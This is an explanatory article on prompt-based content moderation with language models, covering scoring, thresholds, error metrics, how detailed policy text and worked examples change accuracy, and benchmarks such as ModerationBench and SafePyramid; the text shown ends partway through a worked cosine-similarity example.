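# Adapting language-model content moderation through prompts, and how it holds up against adversarial text

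## How a language model is set to moderate text through its prompt

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on those that break them, by removing them, adding a warning label, or sending them to a human moderator for review. Big platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so software checks them first. The core of this software is a classifier, a program that labels each post "violation" or "acceptable" and usually gives a score for how likely a violation is.

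A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text and can follow written instructions, so it can be used to moderate posts. The operator puts the platform's policy, its written rules, into the model's input text (the prompt), then adds the post and asks for a label. The operator can change how the model moderates by editing the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to a given input. This is called prompt-based adaptation. The alternative, fine-tuning, changes the weights through further training on labelled data.

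### Labelling, training and retraining

Before LLMs, platforms had to teach machine-learning classifiers their rules by example. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) describes the usual pipeline: policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label a large set of posts, and training adjusts a model's weights until its labels match the annotators'. The policy text never enters the model. If the platform later changes a rule, the existing labels still reflect the old one, and relabeling the posts is often impractical.

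Good labels take a long time to produce. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the process at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred posts to set the standard, expert reviewers train for a couple of months, and the reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold. Language changes during that time. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) note that classifiers trained on one dataset do worse on others and handle new toxic terms badly.

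The best-known trained classifier is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scores text from 0 to 1 for attributes such as toxicity and threat. Jigsaw announced in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end on December 31, 2026, because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

### The parts of a moderation prompt

Here is an invented prompt for a football forum. The model receives the right-hand column as one continuous text.

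| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rules | Flag posts that insult another member. Members may criticise a team, a referee or an argument as harshly as they like. |
| Examples | "You have the brains of a corner flag" breaks the rules: Yes. "Worst refereeing I have seen all season" does not: No. |
| Request to reason | First write one sentence on the target of the post. |
| Notes on context | Most members are Scottish. "Numpty" means a silly person and is usually friendly teasing. |
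| The post | "Offside? Get your eyes tested, ya numpty." |
| Output format | On the last line write only Yes if the post breaks the rules, or No if it does not. |

The rules, the post and an output format are enough for a working prompt, and the other parts are optional. A labelled post included in the prompt is called an in-context example. Prompting without these examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a handful is called few-shot. A chain-of-thought prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before it gives a label.

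Real prompts can contain just the bare minimum. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The prompt assigned the model the role of a moderator and gave it a one-sentence definition of rudeness from Bluesky's moderation service, the post, and an instruction to answer yes or no. For intolerance and threats, the prompt used a different definition.

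The output format matters because other software has to read the answer. In these tests, the models sometimes added extra text around their yes or no. Some open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) exceeded the output length limit on certain posts, which the researchers left out of the analysis. Some commercial providers' content filters blocked posts, and Chou and colleagues counted each block as a "yes". A platform would have to decide how to handle all three cases before going live.

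### From tokens to a score

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

For a classifier, those probabilities are more useful than the written answer. Suppose the prompt has reached the point where the label should come, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 scattered over other tokens. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, turned such numbers into a score by keeping only the two answers that count:

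score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Here that is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), an LLM fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, uses the same fraction with two adjustable constants. One makes the scores more or less extreme, and the other pulls them towards one half. With the settings in its published tests, the constants have no effect and the calculation is the same as the formula above. The arithmetic does not depend on the fine-tuning. ShieldGemma's developers scored OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 in the same way, from the probability of its first token. Meta's safety classifier, described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), is built around the same idea. Its answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, so the first token's probability serves as the score.

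The score depends partly on factors unrelated to the post. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) examines models that must answer A or B. A model may favour the token A whatever it stands for, so the researchers kept the statement fixed, swapped the meanings of the two letters and measured how much the probability changed. The effect was large enough that they randomised the letters in all their experiments.

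When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, the reasoning has often already stated the conclusion, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 and hardly separates doubtful cases from clear ones. To address this, Liu and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning for each post and averaged the scores. On one of Meta's tasks, this added 3 to 5 percentage points to the share of violations caught at 90% precision, and the gain levelled off at about four samples. The method requires running the model several times per post, which is a lot of extra computation for a gain of a few points.

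If a provider does not expose token probabilities, the operator can ask the model to include a rating in its written response. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) had the model return a yes or no, a severity from 1 to 5, the rules broken and an explanation.

### The threshold

The operator turns the score into a decision by picking a threshold and flagging every post that scores at or above it. The post that scored 0.60 goes to a moderator if the threshold is 0.5 and stays up if it is 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable posts. The operator can therefore make moderation stricter or more lenient without changing the model or the prompt, which isn't possible if the model outputs only yes or no.

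Setting the threshold well requires some labelled posts, even when the prompt contains none. Schick and colleagues used 2,000. Liu and colleagues calibrate their threshold on a validation set (labelled posts kept aside) to meet a target for precision, recall or cost. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of LLMs as labellers of online comments, also tries the simpler rule of moving the threshold until the model flags the same share of comments as human raters did.

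### Counting the mistakes

If 2% of 10,000 posts break the rules, there are 200 violations and 9,800 acceptable posts. Recall is the share of violations that a moderator flags, so a moderator that catches 160 of the 200 has a recall of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are violations. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either one is low.

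| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 98 | 980 |
| Precision | 62% | 14% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 score | 0.70 | 0.24 |

In the right-hand column, the moderator handles 90% of acceptable posts correctly, but six out of seven flags are mistakes because there are 49 acceptable posts for every violation. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 98% of these posts correctly.

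On a test set that is half violations, the same moderator, at the 10% rate, has a precision of 89%. Researchers often build balanced sets like this because violations are scarce, but precision measured on them does not show what share of the posts in a moderator's queue will be violations. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore takes recall and the false positive rate from its test sets and calculates what precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of posts were harmful. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) points out that most messages to chatbots are benign, so even a small false positive rate causes many false alarms.

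The 2% in the example is realistic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random Bluesky posts, text and images together, and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. On those posts, with the full policy in its prompt, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 score of 0.60. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.58, for an F1 of 0.41. Even at these low precisions, the false positive rates were only about 1.5% and 3.5%. Both models scored an F1 of 0.92 on a second set, which Bluesky's moderators had already labelled and where 84% of posts were unsafe. Recall rose as well, so some of the improvement came from the posts being easier to classify. The random set contained only 27 unsafe posts, so a single post changes its recall by almost four percentage points.

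Chou and colleagues report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Their open-weight models ranged from 91% to 100%. In the example above, where recall is 80%, that nine-point range corresponds to a precision of anywhere from about 15% to 100%.

A model's own threshold for flagging text can be far from that of human raters. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Anthropic's small model Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments on news articles. Using its own cut-off, it flagged 22.3% of them, with 65% recall and a 19% false positive rate. These figures imply that human raters had labelled about 8% of the comments toxic and agreed with only about 22% of Haiku's flags.

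### A short history

The first automatic moderators were lists of banned words. They matched exact strings, so people evaded them with small spelling changes, an early form of obfuscation. Trained classifiers came next. The first used word embeddings, which represent words of similar meaning by similar numbers. Later ones used models such as Google's BERT, which represent each word based on its context.

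Serious attempts to get labels from a prompt alone began around 2021, and their results are now dated. Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text contained, for example, a threat, and compared the answers with Perspective API's labels. The smallest model did no better than chance, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, agreed with Perspective API 87% of the time. *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (Chiu, Collins and Alexander, 2021) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 was between 55% and 67% accurate with no examples or one, on datasets where guessing would give 50%. With a few examples, its accuracy reached up to 85%. *Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) compared the likelihoods of label words such as "respectful" and "toxic", a method that beat Perspective API on six of eight hate speech datasets. The best model, FLAN-T5, had already been trained on toxicity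 detection, so the test did not measure the effect of prompting alone.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposed putting a platform's policy in the prompt and said that this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours, though the company was describing its own product. Kumar and colleagues independently tested a similar approach with the older GPT-3.5, giving it the rules of 95 Reddit communities. Median precision was 83% and median recall about 40%. On the film forum r/movies precision reached 95%, but moderators had removed half the comments in the test. If one comment in fifty broke the rules, the same error rates would give a precision of about 28%. The study also showed a risk of relying on a provider's model, since updates can change how it moderates. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, with the prompt and comments unchanged,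 median recall fell from 63% to 40% while precision rose from 75% to 83%.

Since then the prompts have grown longer, and some developers now train models to follow whatever policy the prompt contains. Platform policies are long. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's.

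## Putting the rules in the prompt

Even policies of that length fit into a modern model's prompt, but a policy written for users can leave out much of what a classifier needs. The prompt has to spell out the missing details, which a trained classifier would learn from labelled posts.

### What the policy text has to contain

Majumdar and colleagues divide a moderation policy into label descriptions, rationale and details. A label description defines one kind of violation in a sentence. The rationale sets out the platform's principles and the reasons for its rules. The details list what each label covers and what it leaves out. For Bluesky's label "rude", the parts look roughly like this:

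| Part | Content for the label "rude" |
|---|---|
| Label description | Impolite posts, including crude or disrespectful language, that serve no constructive purpose. |
| Rationale | Members should respect others, so the platform forbids harassment and bullying. |
| Details | Harsh criticism with some substance is fine. So is crude language about a situation or an object, or as a figure of speech, if it does not attack a person or group. |

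The post "This bloody printer has jammed again" fits the label description because it uses crude language to no constructive purpose, but it is acceptable because the poster is swearing at a printer.

The policy's wording and layout also affect how a model labels content. Palla and colleagues rewrote a policy in several ways, keeping its meaning nearly the same, and tested the versions with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. Bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and long-winded phrasing gave the lowest. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version both reached about 79% but labeled some requests differently. An operator who checks only overall accuracy after an edit can therefore miss changed outcomes for particular users.

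In a second test, the researchers kept adding new facts and examples to the policy, and average accuracy rose, though the amount varied by category. Lengthening a policy seems to help when the added text gives new information and to hurt when it only repeats what is already there.

### One statement under successive versions of a rule

Because the policy is part of the input, anyone can hold the post and the model fixed and change only the rule. Karg's site *Would it stay up?* does this with 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules, dating from 2022 to 2026. Visitors pick a test statement, and CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, gives a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score under each version. If the verdict changes from one version to the next, the new wording is responsible. The verdicts apply only to the written rules, and the platforms' moderators and software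 may act differently.

Before putting a rule in the prompt, Karg adds headings and names for the criteria and removes passages on rationale, enforcement and reporting. He keeps the platform's own sentences for the rest. Some rules provide for milder outcomes than removal, such as reduced reach or a warning label. Karg asks the model about each outcome separately, because asking about two at once shifted its answers.

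Karg wrote one test statement, a criticism of immigration policy, as an example of speech that should stay up. Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include immigration status. The model marks the statement for removal under Snapchat's 2022, 2024 and March 2026 versions, and also under TikTok's 2023 rule, with 73% confidence. Karg counts all of these as mistakes and blames the short, broad wording, which gives the model little basis for distinguishing criticism of a policy from an attack on migrants. A human moderator would probably make that distinction without help, but for the model, the operator may need to add a sentence such as "Criticism of immigration policy is allowed."

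Karg marks any verdict below 65% confidence as borderline, and most of the known mistakes fall below that threshold. On the Snapchat rules, though, the model was wrong with up to 79% confidence, so sending only borderline verdicts to a person would have missed some errors.

### Four levels of detail on real posts

The largest test of how much detail helps is ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026. It contains 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images. Two of the researchers labelled every post by hand using Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged each post without the conversation around it. A post counts as "unsafe" if it needs one of Bluesky's labels. That does not always mean removal, since Bluesky permits consensual adult content if it carries the right label.

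The posts come in four subsets of 1,000:

| Subset | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampled from all public posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Sampled from posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Posts without a Bluesky label that were closest in meaning to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Sampled from verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

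The researchers tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones with four versions of the prompt. The shortest contained only the label descriptions (242 words). The others added the rationale (1,574 words), the details (1,198 words) or both.

The researchers partly reconstructed the details, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its moderators follow. For labels that Bluesky applies automatically, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet turn the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier Bluesky uses, into policy points. For "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", which human moderators apply, they drew on Bluesky's transparency report. The experiment therefore measures the value of detailed rules in general, and Bluesky's internal rules might work better or worse.

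With the full policy, the best models and Bluesky's own system scored as follows. The first three columns of figures are for the random posts.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on near-moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
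| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

Bluesky scored zero on the near-moderated posts because the researchers picked only posts that it had left unlabelled. But over a third of those posts were unsafe, and the models found most of the unsafe ones. None of the four models flagged any post in the safe subset.

On the random posts, Gemini and Gemma each caught about 18 of the 27 violations. Gemini wrongly flagged about 15 acceptable posts and Gemma about 25, which explains the gap between their F1 scores. Bluesky's system caught about three violations and flagged no acceptable posts. Its automatic labels require a high score from Hive, for example 0.90 for sexual activity and 0.96 for self-harm, so it avoids wrong flags but misses many violations. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, but a platform that acts on flags without human review might reasonably prefer Bluesky's balance.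 The models seem a better choice if someone reviews their flags.

### Why detailed rules reduce over-flagging

With only label descriptions in the prompt, the models generally flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the rationale reduced flagging for most models but not all, and sometimes increased it slightly when the prompt already had the details.

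The "rude" label suggests why, since its description is broad enough to cover many ordinary posts and the details exclude most of them. The details for "threat" likewise exclude dark humour and exaggeration, and those for "intolerant" exclude harsh political argument. For the image labels, the details replace a vague phrase such as "sexually suggestive" with a list of things to look for.

Narrowing a label in this way helps most when violations are rare. Suppose a model flags 80 out of 1,000 posts and 20 of those flags are correct, for a precision of 25%. If a new exception removes 40 of the wrong flags, precision rises to 50% and recall stays the same. Five out of six of the moderated posts were unsafe, so there were few wrong flags to remove, and the extra detail barely changed F1.

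The way the researchers labeled their data may explain part of the gain. They wrote decision rules for hard cases such as political criticism and figurative threats, and the details in the prompt cover some of the same cases, so a model given those details was using distinctions close to the annotators' own. The same would happen on a real platform if the operator put the moderators' guidelines in the prompt, which is a good reason to do so.

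The level of detail changed few individual decisions. On the random posts, 95% of Gemma's decisions and 96% of Qwen's were the same under all four prompts. But the remaining 4% to 5% is 40 or 50 posts, more than the number of violations in the set.

The full policy slowed Gemma slightly, from about 61 posts a minute with label descriptions alone to 49. The cost of labelling all 4,000 posts with the commercial models rose more, from $17 to about $63 with GPT-5.6, partly because it produced longer reasoning, and from about $26 to $41 with Gemini. With the full policy, both models cost between one and two cents per post. Showing Gemini past decisions instead of detailed rules gave almost the same F1 on random posts but cost nearly three times as much.

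### When models apply the same policy differently

Under the full policy, Gemma and Qwen gave most of the moderated posts the same label. After each decision, the researchers asked the model to explain it and quote the relevant parts of the policy. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules never appeared in either model's quotations.

The two models mostly quoted the same rules when they agreed on a label, but their quotations diverged more when they disagreed. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule fell from 0.82 to 0.58. For example, one post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma labelled it a threat and quoted the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen found it acceptable and quoted the passage that allows provocative political opinions. The policy does not make clear which rule takes precedence.

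The models supplied these quotations after deciding, so the quotations show which passages fit a decision but are weak evidence of what led the model to it. A moderator should treat such an explanation as an argument to check.

Two of the researchers then chose the better decision in each disagreement. Cohen's kappa for their choices was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.25 for their judgments of which model had quoted the more fitting rules. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it acceptable, the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

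The annotators' kappa for the original labelling of the whole benchmark was 0.81. Posts on which two capable models disagree are likely to be hard, so some drop in agreement was to be expected. But these posts may have no agreed answer to score a model against. The platform has to decide what it wants and write that into the policy. Comparing two models' answers on the same posts is an easy way to find the rules that need more detail.

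### Naming every broken rule

A model can give the right yes-or-no label while misunderstanding the policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) therefore requires models to list every rule that a text breaks. The benchmark has 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of rising difficulty. Chatbot conversations differ from social media posts, but moderating either requires applying written rules to a text.

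In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store voice recordings from smart home devices without asking for consent each time. The easiest policy has 17 rules that the model can check separately. One forbids the chatbot from outlining steps for collecting such recordings without asking the people recorded, and the chatbot breaks this rule. Other rules cover related subjects that never come up, such as reversing the anonymisation of voice data, and a model should not list these as broken.

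The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. Under one exception, the ban on outlining the steps no longer applies if the user mentions that children are involved and the chatbot acknowledges the risk. The chatbot must then describe a way to verify parental consent, or it breaks the exception rule instead. Conditions make a rule stricter. For example, the chatbot may normally give sample code if it recommends professional advice, but when the user mentions a tight deadline, it must also warn about legal penalties.

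The hardest level rewrites the policy in terms of an invented regulatory framework. The model has to learn, for example, that a conversation enters "Lapsed Standing" once the chatbot has provided ready-to-use technical material and the user has disclosed that the company lacks the required registration. That status affects how other rules apply.

The table gives the share of conversations in which a model named exactly the right set of rules. It includes gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an OpenAI model trained to apply whatever policy it receives. In the one-at-a-time tests, the researchers asked about each rule separately, supplied the parts of the policy relevant to it, and then combined the answers.

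| | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best average on a score that allows small errors. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on exact matches with the whole policy, both for separate rules (58.1%) and for the invented framework (13.7%). The scores exclude conversations that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5.

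These percentages come from much stricter scoring than ordinary accuracy figures. The average conversation breaks about six rules, and a model that finds only five of them fails, even though it would have been right to label the conversation a violation. Zhang and colleagues also report the overall disagreement between GPT-5.5's lists and the correct ones. Their figures imply that the model got about 0.6 rules wrong per conversation at the easiest level, one at the middle level, and two to three at the hardest. The policies average 16, 29 and 33 rules, so the error rate per rule is around 4% at the first two levels and 6% to 9% at the hardest. Much of the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% therefore comes from having more rules to get right.

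With separate rules, GPT-5.5 most often went wrong by matching words while ignoring the rest of the sentence. One rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI could earn co-authorship by writing a lot of the text. The chatbot said that some people might argue this but that most guidelines rule it out, and GPT-5.5 counted this as a violation. A moderation model that made the same mistake would flag people who quote an insult to criticise it.

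At the middle level, exceptions caused the most errors for most models. To apply an exception, a model has to check all of the exception's conditions and then revise its conclusion about another rule. GPT-5.5 often treated an exception as active because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the other conditions were not met. This mistake can count as two errors, because the model may both excuse the chatbot for breaking a rule and report a breach of an exception that never applied.

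Asking about one rule at a time raised GPT-5.5's score at this level from 35.3% to 51.5%, and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 2.0% to 42.3%. Both models could evidently handle most exceptions when each one appeared next to the rule it modifies. This is a reason for policy writers to keep each exception beside its rule. An operator can also ask about each label separately, as Karg does, though this requires running the model many times per post.

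The same treatment did not help GPT-5.5 on the invented framework, where its score stayed near 12%. The difficulty there comes from the unfamiliar concepts. Words like "threat" and "privacy" appear often in training data, so a model can fall back on their usual meaning when a definition is unclear. "Lapsed Standing" has no usual meaning, so the model must apply the definition every time and keep track of it throughout the conversation. In one case, GPT-5.5 had correctly handled a type of condition in plain language, but when the same type appeared in the invented terms, it listed the conditions as broken rules instead of using them to judge the rules they modify.

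Few platforms write policies this strange, but a milder form of the problem arises whenever a platform gives an ordinary word a special meaning. Bluesky's definition of "rude", for example, excludes most swearing.

The benchmark calls for some caution because language models wrote its conversations and policies and set the correct answers by majority vote. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they reviewed, but a single wrong answer in the key makes a perfect response count as a failure. Nobody has also measured how trained people would do on the same task, so the scores do not show how far the models fall short of human reviewers.

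### Models trained to follow any policy

Several developers have fine-tuned models to follow a policy in the prompt. This training teaches the models how to apply a written policy, so they do not need retraining for each new one.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two such models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and reason about the policy before giving a label. The test in OpenAI's *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* put several policies in the prompt at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The lead is small, and it comes from OpenAI's own data and a comparison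 with a model that is no longer current. TechInformed reported that OpenAI also acknowledged that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow or expensive to run on all content.

CoPE, the model behind Karg's site, is smaller, with 9 billion parameters. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained it on what they call contradictory examples, so that it would interpret policies instead of memorising them. If a post violates one policy but is acceptable under another, the model can label it correctly both times only by using the policy. The developers report that CoPE matched or beat much larger models in seven areas of harm, and it runs on one consumer graphics card. Its errors on Snapchat's rules show that this training does not make up for a vague policy.

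The model in *DynaGuard* (2025) also takes rules from the user and can explain which one a text has broken. Its developers passed these explanations to a second model, which used them to correct its own answers. DynaGuard did badly on SafePyramid. Even when judging one rule at a time, the 8-billion-parameter version named the exact set of broken rules in 6.5% of conversations at the easiest level and almost none at the others. Zhang and colleagues point out that DynaGuard's own benchmark contains many rules about style, such as a ban on emojis, which are easier to check than rules about harm.

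Meta trained Llama Guard to sort text into a fixed list of Meta's harm categories, but an operator can replace that list in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 4 on the random Bluesky posts. Its F1 was 0.14 with Meta's categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that Meta based Llama Guard 4 on, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

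Llama Guard found fewer of the violations than Scout (recall of 0.50 against 0.83), and more of its flags were wrong (precision of 0.16 against 0.30). It often failed to flag rude posts and non-sexual nudity that Bluesky's policy explicitly covers. Fine-tuning on one set of categories had probably fixed much of what the model treats as harmful, and new definitions in the prompt only partly overrode this. Size may also contribute, since Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion.

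A model trained to accept different policies can also perform poorly. The same researchers tested Shieldstral, a new 3-billion-parameter model of this type from the French company Mistral. It caught 96% of the violations among the random posts but flagged 34% of all posts, for an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model. The set-up probably made this worse, because Shieldstral answered a separate question for each of ten labels and the researchers flagged a post if any answer scored above the default threshold of 0.5. Every acceptable post therefore had ten chances to be wrongly flagged. An operator could use some labelled posts to choose a higher threshold.

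This evidence suggests that policy-following models are attractive mainly because they are small and cheap to run. An operator who can afford a strong general-purpose model has no clear reason to expect a policy-following model to be more accurate.

### Retrieving only the relevant rules

An operator with a very long policy can also have software pick out the passages that matter for each post. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a debate between copies of a language model. The system cuts the policy documents into overlapping pieces, converts each piece and the text under review into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and retrieves the pieces closest to the text. One copy of the model then argues from those passages that the text is harmful, and another that it is acceptable. After two rounds, a third copy acts as judge and rates both the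 breach of policy and the practical danger from 1 to 3. The system labels the text unsafe if the two ratings add up to 5 or more.

The system needs no fine-tuning, and changing its policy means changing the documents. To show this, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced their AI safety policies with Wikipedia's vandalism policy and ran the system on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly. Its underlying model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 86% as a simple judge, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also scored 90%. The system's lead over the simple judge is only four edits, which could easily be luck. The result shows that the system can apply an unfamiliar policy, but not that the debate improves accuracy on it.

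The breadth of the documents did seem to affect accuracy. On a set of 300 chatbot responses, the system using gpt-oss-20b was 84% accurate when it could draw on one safety policy and about 89% accurate when it could draw on two.

The debate takes five model responses where a single prompt takes one, so it is slower and costs more. Retrieval also carries a risk for policies with many exceptions. The system looks for passages that resemble the text under review, and an exception in another part of the policy may use quite different words. If the search misses it, the model will apply the rule without the exception.

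## Putting worked examples in the prompt

An operator can use in-context examples to show the model how moderators have applied a rule, instead of describing the rule more precisely. A prompt may contain two examples or two hundred. Platforms already keep records of past decisions, so examples are often easier to produce than better rules. The drawback is that the model has to work out what each decision depended on.

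### How an example changes the answer

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, a study of content filters that users can adjust for themselves, describe prediction from examples like this:

label = the y with the highest P(y | t, D, x)

Here t is the task description, D is the set of examples, x is the new post and y is a possible label. Changing D changes the input, so the same weights produce different probabilities. The model processes each token using the tokens before it, and relies most on those it has learned to treat as relevant. It therefore uses the example posts and their labels when it predicts the new post's label.

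The football forum post "Offside? Get your eyes tested, ya numpty." might score 0.60 without examples in the prompt. If the operator adds two posts in which members cheerfully call each other numpties, both labelled "No", the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" might change to 0.27 and 0.63, for a score of 0.30. If the operator deletes the two posts, the score goes back to 0.60.

Worked examples only help if the model can find the relevant one. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested this by placing an exact copy of the post being classified, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Three of the four models almost always gave the right label. The fourth, Qwen 2.5, got worse as the number of unrelated examples grew.

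### How many examples to include

Wu and colleagues were trying to detect illicit promotion, advertisements for illegal goods and services such as drugs, forged certificates and gambling. They built a set of 5,600 texts, half illicit and half benign, taking equal numbers from two existing collections, one of Twitter posts and one of texts that advertisers had planted in search results by abusing reputable websites. They kept a fifth for testing and used the other 4,480 as the pool of possible examples. A second set of 6,500 texts covers 12 illicit categories and a benign one. Most of its texts are in Chinese and about a fifth are in English.

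The models were open-weight and mostly had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than today's best. The smallest, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, failed to give a valid label up to 59% of the time, and the researchers dropped it.

They first chose examples at random and varied the number from 0 to 128. On the yes-or-no task, Mistral, Llama and Qwen improved steadily up to 32 examples and then levelled off. With 13 categories, all the models were still improving at 128. These results may differ less than they seem to, because 128 examples over 13 categories is only about ten per category, fewer than the 16 per label at which the yes-or-no task levelled off.

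Adding examples does not improve results as steadily on other tasks. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025), Llama's F1 on one hyperpartisan news dataset fell from 0.75 with one random example to 0.62 with four and 0.59 with ten. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025), models judged whether a YouTube video was harmful from its title. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was 69% accurate without examples and 78% accurate with eight, and increasing the number to 14 made no difference.

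Even with many examples, results can depend heavily on which ones are chosen. *SMARTER* (2025) gave commercial models 16 examples of each of six kinds of implicit hate. Across three random draws of examples, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5-chat ranged from 0.29 to 0.51. An operator who gets a bad result from one set has therefore learned little about whether examples help. For a yes-or-no rule, about 30 examples is a reasonable starting point, but the operator should try several sets on labelled posts kept aside for testing.

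### Choosing examples by similarity

Rather than use the same examples for every post, software can pick the ones most similar to the post under review. This takes four steps:

1. An embedding model converts every labelled post in the pool into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning.
2. When a new post arrives, the same model converts it too.
3. The software measures how closely the new vector points in the same direction as each stored one.
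4. It puts the closest posts and their labels in the prompt, followed by the new post.

The usual measure in step 3 is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

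Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a member of the football forum writes "Our keeper has the reflexes of a fridge", and its vector is (2, 2, 1), with length 3. The post is acceptable because members may criticise the team. The pool contains four labelled posts, with invented vectors:

| Labelled post | Breaks the rules? | Vector | Length | Cosine similarity |
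|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our striker has the first touch of a wardrobe" | No | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| "You have the brains of a corner flag" | Yes | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| "Go and lie down, you absolute fridge" | Yes | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| "Tuesday's kick-off moves to 7.45" | No | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | 0/9 = 0 |

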